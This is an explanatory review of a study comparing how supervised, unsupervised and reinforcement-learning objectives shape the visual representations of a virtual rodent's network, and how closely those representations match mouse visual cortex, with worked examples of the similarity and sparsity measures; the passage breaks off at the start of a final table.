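# Grace Lindsay on how training objectives shape representations in artificial networks

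## The question and the design of the study

How an artificial neural network learns to encode images depends on its wiring, its training images and the goal of its training. These usually vary together from one network to the next, which makes it hard to tell how much the goal matters. In *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the goal's effect by comparing eight kinds of training on one network design and one family of images. They found that the networks came to encode images differently. The one trained by trial and error, for reward, differed most from the rest, and it matched recordings from mouse visual cortex as well as or better than the others.

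Grace Lindsay, the first author, is a computational neuroscientist who was then a research fellow at University College London. The NYU Center for Data Science page *Grace Lindsay* now lists her as assistant professor of psychology and data science. Her co-authors were Josh Merel of DeepMind, who helped build the simulated animal used in the study, and Tom Mrsic-Flogel and Maneesh Sahani, both of University College London. They posted the preprint on 3 December 2021 and a revised version on 8 February 2022. It seems not to have appeared in a journal or at a conference, though Lindsay gave an invited talk on the subject, *Predicting mouse neural activity*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022.

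### Representations and objectives

The networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, weights and sums them, and passes on a result. An image produces a pattern of activity in every layer, one number per unit, and that pattern is the layer's representation of the image. Neuroscientists likewise use "representation" for the pattern of activity across neurons in a brain area.

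A training objective is the quantity that training makes a network improve, such as the share of images it labels correctly or the accuracy with which it redraws them. A training algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights in whatever direction improves that quantity. The representations are the patterns that the final weights produce, and nobody specifies them by hand. Two networks trained on different objectives could therefore still develop much the same representations, since edges and surfaces are useful for nearly everything.

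In supervised learning, the network learns to predict a target, typically a label, that is provided with each input. In unsupervised learning, it receives only the inputs. Much unsupervised learning today is "self-supervised", meaning the training procedure creates a prediction task from the inputs themselves, such as filling in a missing patch of a picture. Contrastive learning is a self-supervised method that trains the network to give related inputs, such as two successive video frames, similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones.

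Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) stress in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* that nobody tells the agent which action was correct. It either gets a reward or doesn't, and it has to explore to find out which behavior brings the most reward over time. Its actions also affect what it sees next, which is not true of a network that sorts photographs.

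Botvinick and colleagues had a reason to expect that reward would shape representations differently. A supervised network gives similar representations to images that share a label, whereas an agent trained with reward tends to group images by what they imply for its task. For example, two views down a corridor might be identical except for a dark strip across the floor. A network that labels scenes can call both "corridor", but if the strip is a gap, an agent has to jump in one case and not in the other. Botvinick and colleagues also pointed to weaknesses of reward as a teacher. A game of chess yields one reward, at the end, which gives little information about the opening moves, and representations shaped only by reward may be useless outside the tasks that produced them. Nobody could have predicted how much a visual network trained with reward would differ from supervised and unsupervised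 ones.

### Networks as models of the brain

The question also matters to neuroscientists, because they use trained networks as models of vision. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, reviewed that practice the year before the preprint. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image and then pool the results over neighboring positions, a design that goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's mid-century recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Lindsay argued that this resemblance cannot validate the model, because engineers built it in. A good model should also resemble the brain in ways that nobody engineered.

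The review's main example was a 2014 experiment in which researchers recorded neurons in V4 and IT, two later stages of the visual system, while macaques looked at pictures of objects. They then tried to predict each neuron's response from the activity of a network's units. Networks that recognized objects better also predicted the neurons better. The last layer best predicted responses in IT, and the layer before it best predicted those in V4. Results like these encouraged researchers to vary how a network is trained, see how its match with the brain changes, and infer why biological vision has the features it has.

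According to Lindsay, as of early 2020 supervised networks captured neural representations better than unsupervised ones, even though researchers assumed that the brain must use unsupervised learning because supervised training takes a huge number of labels. She reported no comparison with reinforcement learning but remarked that one "would be interesting". She also noted that the networks matched rodent brains much less closely than primate brains, and that a fuller account of vision might need tasks that involve a body, such as navigation or handling objects. The 2021 preprint seems to be an attempt to address all of these points at once.

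By late 2021 several groups had found that contrastive networks predict brain data well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain* (Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues, June 2021) tested networks that had learned to play a 3D computer game. These networks predicted responses in early visual areas about as well as a supervised network did, and responses in higher areas less well. That study compared each network with the brain, but two networks can predict brain data equally well and still differ a good deal from each other. Lindsay and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had directly compared the representations of a reward-trained network with those of networks trained in the other ways.

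### The virtual rodent

The study's agent is a simulated rat. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2020) built its body in a physics simulator for *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, using measurements of laboratory rats. The body has 38 controllable degrees of freedom, so the network that drives it must output 38 numbers at every step. The rat senses its posture and motion through signals such as joint angles, acceleration and paw contact, and a camera on its head provides color images of 64 by 64 pixels. The images are egocentric, meaning that they show the world from the animal's viewpoint and change whenever it moves its head.

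A single network learned four tasks. In bowl escape, the rodent must climb out of a hilly, bowl-shaped region, and its reward grows with its distance from the center. In gaps run, it earns reward by traveling down a corridor at a target speed, jumping over gaps in the floor. In maze forage, it gets a reward only when it reaches one of the orbs scattered through a maze. In the two-tap task, it must touch an orb with a forepaw and then touch it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100. The agent receives no cue about which task it is in and must infer the task from what it sees.

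The agent's visual encoder first turns the image into a representation that the rest of the network can use. A separate small network encodes the body's posture and motion. Both feed a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from moment to moment and so works as a memory. This network learns to estimate future reward, and another recurrent stage chooses the movements. Merel and colleagues had concentrated on the recurrent stages and how they produce behavior. Lindsay and colleagues took the trained visual encoder out of the agent and studied it.

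### Eight networks and a control

Every network in the comparison uses the same encoder architecture, a small ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers). The encoder ends in a layer of 128 units, and the training objective determines what comes after that layer.

| Network | Training | What the system has to do | Size of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Supervised | Predict the reward that follows the image | 1 |
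| Task | Supervised | Identify which of the four tasks the image comes from | 4 |
| Orientation | Supervised | Predict the body's yaw, roll and pitch | 3 |
| All-task | Supervised | Make all three predictions together | 8 |
| Autoencoder | Unsupervised | Reconstruct the image | 64 × 64 × 3 |
| Variational autoencoder | Unsupervised | Reconstruct the image from a randomly sampled code | 64 × 64 × 3 |
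| Contrastive predictive coding | Unsupervised | Tell whether two images are consecutive frames | 1 |
| Agent's visual encoder | Reinforcement | Earn high reward in the four tasks | 38 |
| Untrained control | None | Nothing; its weights stay random | – |

The targets for the supervised networks came from logs of the rodent's behavior. Rewards in the maze and two-tap tasks are rare, so for the reward network the researchers assigned small rewards to several frames leading up to each one. They also scaled the rewards in every task to the same maximum. Even with these changes, a single frame may not contain enough information to predict the coming reward, which limits how well this network can perform. Comparing it with the agent is still useful because both learn from reward, but the reward network only predicts the reward for the next action and never has to act to obtain it.

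The autoencoder compresses the 12,288 numbers that make up an image into its 128-unit layer, then rebuilds the image with a network that mirrors the ResNet. To do this well, it must keep whatever information helps to rebuild the image, whether or not it is useful to a rodent. The variational autoencoder turns each image into a range of possible codes, draws one at random and rebuilds the image from that. An added penalty keeps the codes close to a standard distribution. The contrastive method is contrastive predictive coding. The untrained control shows how much of a representation comes from the architecture alone.

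Lindsay and colleagues made three copies of each network except the agent's encoder, starting each copy from different random weights. They had only one copy of the agent's encoder, with weights from the virtual rodent project. Comparing copies of the same network shows how much two networks can differ by chance alone. That comparison isn't possible for the agent's encoder, so some of its distance from the other networks could be due to chance in its single training run.

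The study held the architecture and the family of images equal, but other things varied. The agent generated its own images by moving about, and these would have changed as its behavior improved. The other networks learned from a fixed set of images from the agent's exploration, going through it 75 times. The agent's encoder also learned as one part of a larger system with a memory and a body. And its objective was not purely reward. Merel and colleagues found bowl escape hard to learn alongside the other tasks, so they trained an expert on that task alone and used it to weakly guide the multi-task agents. The design therefore compares whole ways of learning, of which the objective is the most prominent part. Lindsay and colleagues fairly describe their networks as "embedded within different learning systems".

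### How to compare two representations

There is no obvious way to compare one network's activity directly with another's, because a given unit in the reward network has no counterpart in the autoencoder, and a unit in either has no counterpart among the neurons of a mouse. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares relations between images, testing whether two systems treat the same pairs of images as alike or different. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry*, this means researchers don't have to work out which unit corresponds to which neuron.

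Lindsay and colleagues began with 2,048 test images, drawn equally from the four tasks, and recorded the activity of a layer in response to each. For every pair of images they then computed a dissimilarity,

d = 1 − corr(r₁, r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the layer's activity patterns for the two images and corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across units. If the same units are relatively active for both images and the same units relatively quiet, d is close to 0. It is 1 for patterns that have no linear relation and 2 for patterns that are exact opposites. With 2,048 images there are 2,096,128 pairs, and their dissimilarities fill a large square table, the dissimilarity matrix. The last step is to correlate the table from one network with the table from another.

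A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose that images A and B are two views of the maze and image C shows a gap in the corridor. Network 1 has three units in the layer of interest and network 2 has four, with these activities:

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Network 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 3 |

Take A and B in network 1. Each pattern has a mean of 1, and subtracting it leaves (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). Multiplying these unit by unit and adding up gives 1. The squares within each pattern add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 divided by √(2 × 2), or 0.5, and the dissimilarity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The same sum for every pair gives:

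| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Both networks represent the two maze views as the most similar pair, but the least similar pair is A and C in network 1 and B and C in network 2. Ranking the pairs from most to least similar gives, in the order of the table, 1, 3, 2 for network 1 and 1, 2, 3 for network 2. The Spearman correlation between these rankings is 0.5, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. This comparison works even though the networks have different numbers of units.

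Ranks are safer here because there is seldom reason to expect dissimilarities in one system to be proportional to those in another. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend rank correlations for this reason in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, and Lindsay and colleagues used their software. Lindsay's team also ran the comparison with a second measure, the whitened cosine (equivalent to linear centered kernel alignment), to check that their findings did not depend on the choice of measure.

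RSA has a limitation that Lindsay had already noted in her review. It uses all of a layer's units without reweighting them, while methods that fit a model to each neuron can give more weight to the units that help predict it. A network might therefore contain everything needed to predict a brain area and still get a poor RSA score, because its other units change the overall pattern of similarities. This matters less when comparing networks with one another, since the researchers wanted to know about the overall pattern. They measured it at four depths, labeled R1 to R4, with R4 the final layer of 128 units.

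## How the networks' representations differed

Lindsay and colleagues first checked how well the networks had learned. All the supervised and unsupervised networks performed acceptably, but some did better than others. For example, the variational autoencoder reconstructed images much more accurately than the standard autoencoder. Some differences between representations may therefore reflect how well a network learned, not only what it was trained to do.

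### Similarity from layer to layer

Copies of the same network ended up with very similar representations, so chance is unlikely to be the main reason that representations differed between networks with different objectives.

In R1, the first recorded layer, many pairs of networks had similarity scores close to 1, whatever their objectives. By R4, many scores were near 0, so you could infer almost nothing about one network from which images the other represents as alike. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the objective more strongly influences later layers, which are closer to the output that training is meant to improve.

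The agent's encoder was the least similar to the other networks on average, most clearly in R1 to R3. The task classifier was among its closest matches in R1, R3 and R4, followed by the all-task network. This is plausible, since the agent has to recognize its task by sight. But the test images came from four settings that look quite different. Any two networks that separate mazes from corridors will agree to some extent, so the match doesn't show that the encoder and the classifier have much else in common.

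The agent's average may also be low partly because of which networks were compared. The all-task network learned the same targets as the other three supervised networks, and both autoencoders reconstruct images, so each of these networks was compared with at least one that had similar training, which raised its average. The agent had no such counterpart, but neither did the contrastive network, which was less of an outlier.

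Untrained networks had representations fairly similar to those of trained ones. This resemblance must come from the architecture and the images, since two images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activity even when the filters are random. The resemblance had faded by R4 for many trained networks, but it stayed fairly strong for the two autoencoders and the orientation network.

Lindsay and colleagues also studied how each network transforms an image by comparing its four layers with the image's pixels and with the agent's 38 outputs. Across the layers of the agent's encoder, the arrangement of the images shifted gradually from one that resembled the pixels toward one that resembled the agent's actions, while the untrained networks stayed close to the pixels. The agent again differed most from the other networks, but the autoencoder was nearly as different, and copies of the same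 network varied more on this measure.

Two networks can have a low similarity score and still hold the same information. To find out what R4 contains, the researchers trained simple linear models to read the task, the reward and the body's orientation from its activity. The supervised networks did well on whatever they had learned to predict. The variational autoencoder and the contrastive network did fairly well on all three. The agent's encoder did well on the task and relatively well on reward and orientation. Even untrained networks allowed good task classification, so that result is weak evidence about learning. The reward and orientation results are more informative and suggest that the agent differs more in how it arranges the images than in which facts it encodes. They only partly answer Botvinick and colleagues' worry that reward-trained representations may be useless elsewhere,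 because all three variables belong to the agent's own world.

### Sparsity and dimensionality

From R2 onward, the agent's encoder gave most pairs of images very different patterns of activity, with correlations near zero or negative. The task classifier gave many of the same pairs fairly similar patterns.

Units that respond to only a few images each could produce this effect. Lindsay and colleagues measured that selectivity, or sparsity, for each unit as

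s = [1 − (1/n) × (Σrᵢ)² / Σrᵢ²] / (1 − 1/n),

where n is the number of images and rᵢ is the unit's response to image i. With four images, it works out like this:

| Responses to four images | Sum, squared | Sum of squares | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 16 | 6 | 0.44 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

In the middle row, 16 / (6 × 4) is about 0.67, and (1 − 0.67) / 0.75 is about 0.44. The agent's units were sparser than the other networks', particularly in R3 and R4. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may naturally produce sparse activity as a way of telling visual situations apart.

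They also measured dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies across images. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation, then the next greatest at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction has an eigenvalue μᵢ, which is the amount of variance along it. The participation ratio combines them:

PR = (Σμᵢ)² / Σμᵢ².

If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2. Activity varies in three directions, but so unevenly that they count as two. The researchers' second measure was the number of components needed to account for 85% of the variance. In this example the first two components cover only 83%, so the answer is 3. The second measure gave these results for R4:

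| Network | Components needed in R4 | Size of output |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.33 | 1 |
| Orientation | 3.67 | 3 |
| Task | 4.33 | 4 |
| Contrastive | 5.33 | 1 |
| All-task | 7 | 8 |
| Variational autoencoder | 8 | 12,288 |
| Autoencoder | 10.67 | 12,288 |
| Agent's visual encoder | 22 | 38 |

The fractions are averages over three copies. Lindsay and colleagues point out that the supervised networks use roughly as many dimensions as their tasks have outputs. Extrapolating from this, they describe the agent's encoder as performing a 22-dimensional task. The extrapolation is shaky because the contrastive network uses about five dimensions to answer a yes-or-no question, and the autoencoders use around ten to produce more than twelve thousand numbers.

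Untrained networks also had high dimensionality in R4, so the other objectives seem to remove dimensions that were there from the start, and the agent's training may have removed fewer of them. The agent's encoder was also sparser than the untrained networks, so training probably changed it more than its dimensionality suggests.

The agent's sparsity, its dimensionality and its low similarity to other networks are probably related. In an extreme case, which the agent is nowhere near, each image would activate its own single unit. Sparsity would then be at its maximum, dimensionality would be limited only by the number of images, and every pair of images would be equally dissimilar, which would leave no ranking of pairs to compare with another network's.

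Lindsay and colleagues found the same broad trends when they showed the networks photographs of natural scenes, though the agent's lead in dimensionality was smaller. Some unsupervised networks matched the agent's sparsity or dimensionality at certain layers, but none matched it throughout.

### Does vision guide the next movement?

The agent's high dimensionality may come from having to produce 38 movement commands at every step. To test this, Lindsay and colleagues trained networks to predict the agent's recorded actions. A network that received only the image did very poorly. They then added a small network for the body-sense input (posture and motion) and combined it with the visual encoder in a shared layer. This greatly improved the predictions, but the network had learned to set its visual encoder's activity to zero. Removing the images made almost no difference, and a network with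 body-sense input alone did about as well, with an r² of about 0.4 (about 40% of the variation in the actions). Predictions based on the agent's own encoder were also poor.

Yet the rodent needs vision to recognize its task and perform well. Lindsay and colleagues infer that it uses vision over longer periods, through the recurrent networks, to identify goals and plan longer-term actions.

Earlier results from Merel and colleagues fit this account. Activity in the recurrent core, the stage that estimates future reward, typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds, while activity in the stage that chooses movements changed within fractions of a second. When the researchers silenced core units during the two-tap task, the rodent could still do its spinning jump but sometimes missed the orb. Silencing units in the last movement stage disrupted the jump itself. The core therefore appears to help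 direct movements toward things in the environment. This support is indirect because the researchers silenced core units, not the visual input.

The action-prediction test is imperfect evidence for the inference, because a network that learns by imitation may neglect vision even when vision would help. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, studied robot arms that learn from demonstrations, using both images and the position of the gripper. They argue that the gripper signal reduces training error faster, so the network learns too little from the images. In one experiment, they ran a vision-only controller on an assembly task and, for ten steps at a time, replaced its actions with those of a controller that had both inputs. This did little harm while the arm was continuing a movement, but noticeable harm when the arm had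 to locate a target and change what it was doing.

Vision can also guide a robot's next action without body-sense input. The robots in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) had wide-angle cameras on their wrists and learned movements relative to the gripper's current position. Removing the body-sense input raised their average success rate from 6% to 64% in tests of horizontal generalization.

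A single frame from a head-mounted camera reveals little about where the legs are in their stride, which may be why the rodent's vision-only network failed. Competition from body sense can't be the reason, since that network had no other input. An image of a gap might show whether the rodent should jump but not be enough to predict 38 commands. Such frames may also be rare, in which case they would barely affect a score averaged over all frames.

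The 60% of variation that body sense leaves unexplained also doesn't all have to come from vision, because the agent chooses its movements partly at random and no input could predict that part. Merel and colleagues also gave the movement stage a direct connection from the encoded inputs, so visual information can reach it without passing through the core. The results are good evidence that vision contributes little to most individual movements, but weaker evidence that it works mainly through long-term plans.

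### Is the training objective the cause?

The seven other trained networks provide good evidence that objectives shape representations. They shared an architecture, a set of images and most training settings, and copies of each network closely matched one another. The supervised and unsupervised networks started from different distributions of random weights, but this difference seems minor.

The agent's difference from the other networks is harder to explain. Lindsay and colleagues acknowledge that its encoder belonged to a different learning system, and that studying such a module in isolation gives only a limited understanding of it. They also mention the lack of further copies, but only as a caveat to the comparison with mice. They do not discuss whether changing data, the number of tasks or weight regularization could explain the agent's sparsity and dimensionality. Those possibilities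 come from comparing their methods with other research.

Random starting weights could matter more in other training setups than the close agreement between these copies suggests. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of each of two image classifiers, changing only the random starting weights. In later layers, the variance shared by two copies' dissimilarity matrices fell to 44% for one design and 71% for the other. They concluded that neuroscientists may need to study groups of networks rather than single ones. According to *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), copies develop matching similarity matrices if their random starting weights are small, but not if they are large.

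Even so, chance alone probably doesn't explain the agent's difference, because Mehrer and colleagues found high agreement in the earliest layers, and the agent differed most in R1 to R3. A second agent would still have been a useful check, and Merel and colleagues had trained several for their own study.

The rest of the agent's system is a more serious alternative explanation. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, trained simulated foragers that all earned reward by staying well fed. Some had a recurrent memory and some had an input that signaled hunger. In agents with neither, the estimate of future reward mostly tracked how soon the next food would arrive. In agents with the hunger signal, it also depended heavily on hunger, and agents with memory could work out their own hunger without the signal. The same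 objective thus led to different representations of future reward. The study did not compare the visual encoders, so its result shows only that such an effect is possible. The rodent's memory and body sense may likewise have changed what its encoder needed to encode.

Another possible cause is the agent's changing training data. Existing evidence suggests that such changes would reduce dimensionality, if they had any effect. In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025), a network's representation lost dimensions and more of its units became inactive when its training labels were reshuffled every 20 epochs, whereas with fixed labels it gained dimensions. Experiments in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggest that units go inactive in reinforcement learning mainly because the targets change, not because the inputs do.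 A unit that hardly ever responds can score high on sparsity, so changing data might explain some of the agent's sparsity, but it can't easily explain the 22 dimensions.

Learning from reward is not enough to produce such a representation, since many other agents that learn from reward lack one. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes repeated findings that agents' representations lose dimensions as their performance declines. The representations of the baseline agents in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) also lost dimensions progressively during training. In *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* (2023), Fang and Stachenfeld trained agents to find a hidden reward in a small grid. Agents that learned from reward alone had more silent units and more similar representations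 of different locations than agents that also learned to predict what would come next.

The evidence on sparsity is mixed. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that training made the representations of an Atari-playing agent much sparser. Among their maze-solving agents, though, sparsity varied widely with the activation function and any extra prediction tasks.

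The number and variety of the rodent's tasks may explain more of its representations' high dimensionality than reinforcement learning does. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents had higher-dimensional representations when they had rewards to predict or additional prediction tasks. The rodent had four tasks, two of which gave frequent rewards. Lindsay and colleagues' results also support this explanation, because the all-task network used 7 dimensions and the networks that learned only one of its predictions used between 1.33 and 4.33. A supervised network with enough varied targets might come closer to the rodent's 22 dimensions.

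Weight regularization is the alternative explanation that best fits the results. Lindsay and colleagues trained all seven of the other networks with a penalty on large weights, while the agent had its own training settings. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) argues mathematically that such a penalty pushes networks toward low-dimensional features, and that a larger penalty does so more strongly. The argument concerns plain stochastic gradient descent, and Lindsay and colleagues used a variant called Adam, so it may not carry over fully. But if the agent's training had a weaker penalty or none, one would expect roughly what they found, with low dimensionality in the seven penalized networks and high dimensionality in the agent and the untrained networks. The penalty can't explain differences among the seven, because it was the same for all of them.

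## How well the networks matched mouse visual cortex

Lindsay and colleagues compared the networks first with one another and then with real mice. The agent has a rodent-like body and does things a rodent might do, so its visual encoder could plausibly resemble a mouse's visual cortex more than the other networks do.

### The recordings and the score

The recordings come from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public dataset, and were made while mice looked at photographs of natural scenes. They were made with two-photon calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active and a microscope tracks the glow of many neurons at once.

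Lindsay and colleagues used data from five visual areas in one genetic line of mice, all from one depth, 175 microns. VISp is the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals enter the cortex. VISl, VISal, VISpm and VISam are higher areas, and the five form a rough hierarchy in that order. Using one line and one depth keeps the sample of neurons uniform, but other kinds of neurons might give different results.

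The researchers shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, the networks' input size, and used RSA to compare each layer with each brain area. The photographs were new to all the networks, because the trained ones had learned only from the rodent's simulated world.

A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so even a perfect model would not match the recordings perfectly. To allow for this, the researchers averaged the responses over a random half of the presentations before comparing them with a network, and repeated this 30 times. They also compared the two halves of each area's data with each other and divided each network's score for that area by the result, which ranged from 0.725 in VISam to 0.889 in VISl. A raw score of 0.30 would become 0.41 in VISam and 0.34 in VISl. The correction makes areas easier to compare, but it can't change which network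 comes first within an area, because it divides all their scores by the same number.

### Which networks matched best

The three networks that best matched mouse visual cortex overall were the reward predictor (supervised learning), the contrastive network (unsupervised learning) and the agent's encoder (reinforcement learning). Unlike the other two, the contrastive network received no information about reward, so a network can match well without learning from reward.

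The agent's second recorded layer, R2, had the highest average score in all five areas. Lindsay and colleagues plotted the scores without listing them, so the size of its lead is hard to judge. The result weakens the idea that the agent processes images in the same stages as a mouse. Ideally, early layers would best match early areas, and later layers would best match later areas, but the agent's layers showed only a trend in that direction.

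The agent's lead over the contrastive network is also uncertain. The agent's score comes from one network, while the contrastive score is an average over three copies. Some of those copies scored higher than the agent, as in VISpm with the contrastive network's R2 layer.

The preprint's wording varies on this point. In the abstract, Lindsay and colleagues write that the agent performed "as well or better" than other models. In the results, they conclude that reinforcement learning "can perform even better" than contrastive learning, but in the discussion they return to "as well as". The cautious versions fit the evidence better, since results from a single agent can't show that one way of learning generally beats another.

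It is unclear whether the agent's unusual sparsity and dimensionality helped it match the mouse. All five mouse areas were moderately sparse, and dimensionality was on average higher in the earlier areas. When the networks viewed photographs, the agent's dimensionality differed most from the other networks' in R2, which was also its best-matching layer, so its dimensionality could be connected to its match. But the reward predictor also matched well, and its final layer had the lowest dimensionality of any network when it viewed the rodent's images.

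### Stronger contrastive networks

In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023), Nayebi, Kong and colleagues compared many more networks with the mouse and concluded that contrastive learning gives the best match. They mainly used neural predictivity, which measures how well a network's activity predicts the responses of individual neurons. They fitted a linear mapping from the network to each neuron using half of the 118 photographs in the Allen dataset, then tested it on the other half. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise. They reported it for the median neuron and the network's best layer.

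Nayebi and colleagues tried several methods of predicting one mouse's neural responses from those of other mice and kept the one that worked best. They then used the same method to predict mouse neural responses from the networks. The best networks predicted these responses 90% as well as other mice did, compared with 56% for a large image classifier used in earlier mouse studies.

Their main results use recordings from Neuropixels probes, which pick up neurons' electrical signals directly and gave more reliable data than calcium imaging. They tested the networks on both kinds of recording:

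| Network | Training | Neuropixels | Calcium imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Contrastive (instance recognition) | 41.33% | 31.60% |
| AlexNet | Supervised | 37.28% | 30.34% |
| Another group's network | Contrastive predictive coding | 36.28% | 29.67% |
| Single-stream | Contrastive (instance recognition) | 38.01% | 30.88% |
| Single-stream | Supervised | 36.21% | 29.73% |
| Single-stream | Autoencoder | 35.99% | 28.69% |
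| Single-stream | None | 32.76% | 28.65% |

AlexNet is an eight-layer network originally designed to classify images, and the single-stream network is a four-layer design based on it. Apart from the untrained network and the one from another group, all of these learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Instance recognition ignores the labels, and the related inputs are randomly cropped and recolored versions of the same photograph.

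With the same architecture and photographs, contrastive training beat supervised training by about 4 percentage points in AlexNet and 2 in the single-stream network. Supervised networks did not improve when they learned from similarly altered images, so the cropping and recoloring alone don't explain the difference. Better object recognition doesn't explain it either. A simple classifier using the contrastive AlexNet's representations labeled only 16% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, while ResNet-152, a much deeper supervised network, labeled 65% correctly but predicted the neurons less well, at 37.74%.

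The networks' scores differed much less on calcium data, where the best network led the untrained single-stream one by only about 3 points, compared with 8.6 on Neuropixels data. A six-stream network trained as an autoencoder predicted the calcium data nearly as well as one trained on instance recognition (31.12% against 31.18%) and better than those trained with three other contrastive methods. Because Lindsay and colleagues also used calcium data, these results are another reason not to read much into small differences between their networks.

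### Why the two studies may agree

Nayebi and colleagues also tested encoders in the virtual rodent, using only its maze task. They trained one encoder on maze images by contrastive learning, then fixed its weights while the rest of the agent learned to collect orbs. They trained another for reward, together with the rest of its agent. Both agents learned from logs of earlier behavior, unlike the agent in the preprint.

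The agent with the reward-trained encoder did better in the maze, with an average reward of 462 against 412. But the contrastive encoder matched mouse cortex better and was more useful for other visual tasks, such as estimating the position and size of objects.

The match also depended on the training images. Encoders trained on ImageNet matched mouse visual cortex better than those trained in the maze, even though a maze seems closer to a mouse's life than photographs that people chose and labeled. One possible reason is that the mice were looking at photographs during the recordings.

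Nayebi and colleagues call these results consistent with the preprint, even though the agent slightly outperformed the contrastive network there. They attribute the difference to the contrastive methods. They consider contrastive predictive coding, which Lindsay and colleagues used, a less powerful method, and it scored well below the best contrastive networks in their tests. All the results could therefore fit one ranking, with the strongest contrastive methods first, reward-trained agents next, and contrastive predictive coding and autoencoders last.

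But neither study tested that whole ranking. The predictive coding network that Nayebi and colleagues tested had its own architecture and training images, so its objective may not be the only reason for its low score. In the preprint, contrastive predictive coding was among the three best methods and some copies beat the agent, so any gap between the two may be small.

The choice of measure could also affect the ranking. In *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale*, Conwell, Mayo and colleagues (2021) used both RSA and neuron-by-neuron prediction to compare the Allen calcium data with networks of one architecture that had learned 24 different visual tasks. Autoencoding and filling in missing parts of an image were among the best tasks for predicting individual neurons, but under RSA they fell to the bottom of the ranking and object recognition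 rose to the top three.

The two measures also gave different results for untrained networks. Of 91 architectures, 17 predicted individual neurons at least as well with random weights as after training on ImageNet. Under RSA, the trained version always scored higher.

Nayebi and colleagues report that their broad conclusions also hold under RSA. But their comparison of the maze encoders used neural predictivity and Neuropixels data, while the preprint used RSA and calcium data. A more direct test would be to train a strong contrastive network on the images from all four rodent tasks, then compare it with several agents on both measures.

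### Recordings from behaving animals

The mice in the Allen recordings were only looking at pictures. An agent that learned from reward might match mouse visual cortex more closely if the mice were also working for a reward.

Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, trained mice and agents on the same task, moving an object into a reward zone. The mice used a joystick and received water when they succeeded. The best-performing agents had many units that tracked how much reward to expect from each position, and many that tracked which way to move from there. Neurons of both kinds were especially common in the mouse's posterior parietal cortex, which the researchers defined to include VISam.

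The resemblance was modest for expected reward. Across the recorded regions, about 23% of the neurons tuned to the object's position tracked expected reward, compared with 18% expected by chance. The evidence for movement choices was stronger, at 17% of the neurons tuned to both position and movement, compared with 6% by chance. All of the agents learned from reward, so the experiment can't show whether another objective would have produced a worse match.

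Reward may play a small part in how mice learn to see. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded up to 90,000 neurons at a time in mice that ran through virtual corridors with different textures on the walls. Some mice could earn water in one corridor, while others ran through the same corridors without reward. In both groups, more neurons in the medial visual areas, which include VISpm and VISam, came to distinguish the textures. Only the rewarded mice developed a signal that predicted reward, and it appeared in anterior areas.

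Most of this visual learning therefore seems not to need reward, which favors unsupervised learning as a model of it. But the experiment covered only weeks of learning, and reward could matter more during early development.

The Mouse vs. AI competition at NeurIPS 2025 let researchers compare their agents with mice doing the same task. Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) describe the task in *Mouse vs. AI*: a mouse runs on a treadmill in front of screens and has five seconds to reach a gray target among virtual trees and grass. The agents learned in the same virtual world. Entrants could not train them on neural data, and an agent had to reach the target in more than half of its trials to qualify.

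The organizers then showed each agent what the mice had seen and fitted a linear mapping from its activity to the recordings, which cover more than 50,000 neurons. The score is the average correlation between predicted and actual activity, using the agent's best layer. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, report these scores for their winning network and some of their other entries:

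| Network | Parameters | Training steps | Score |
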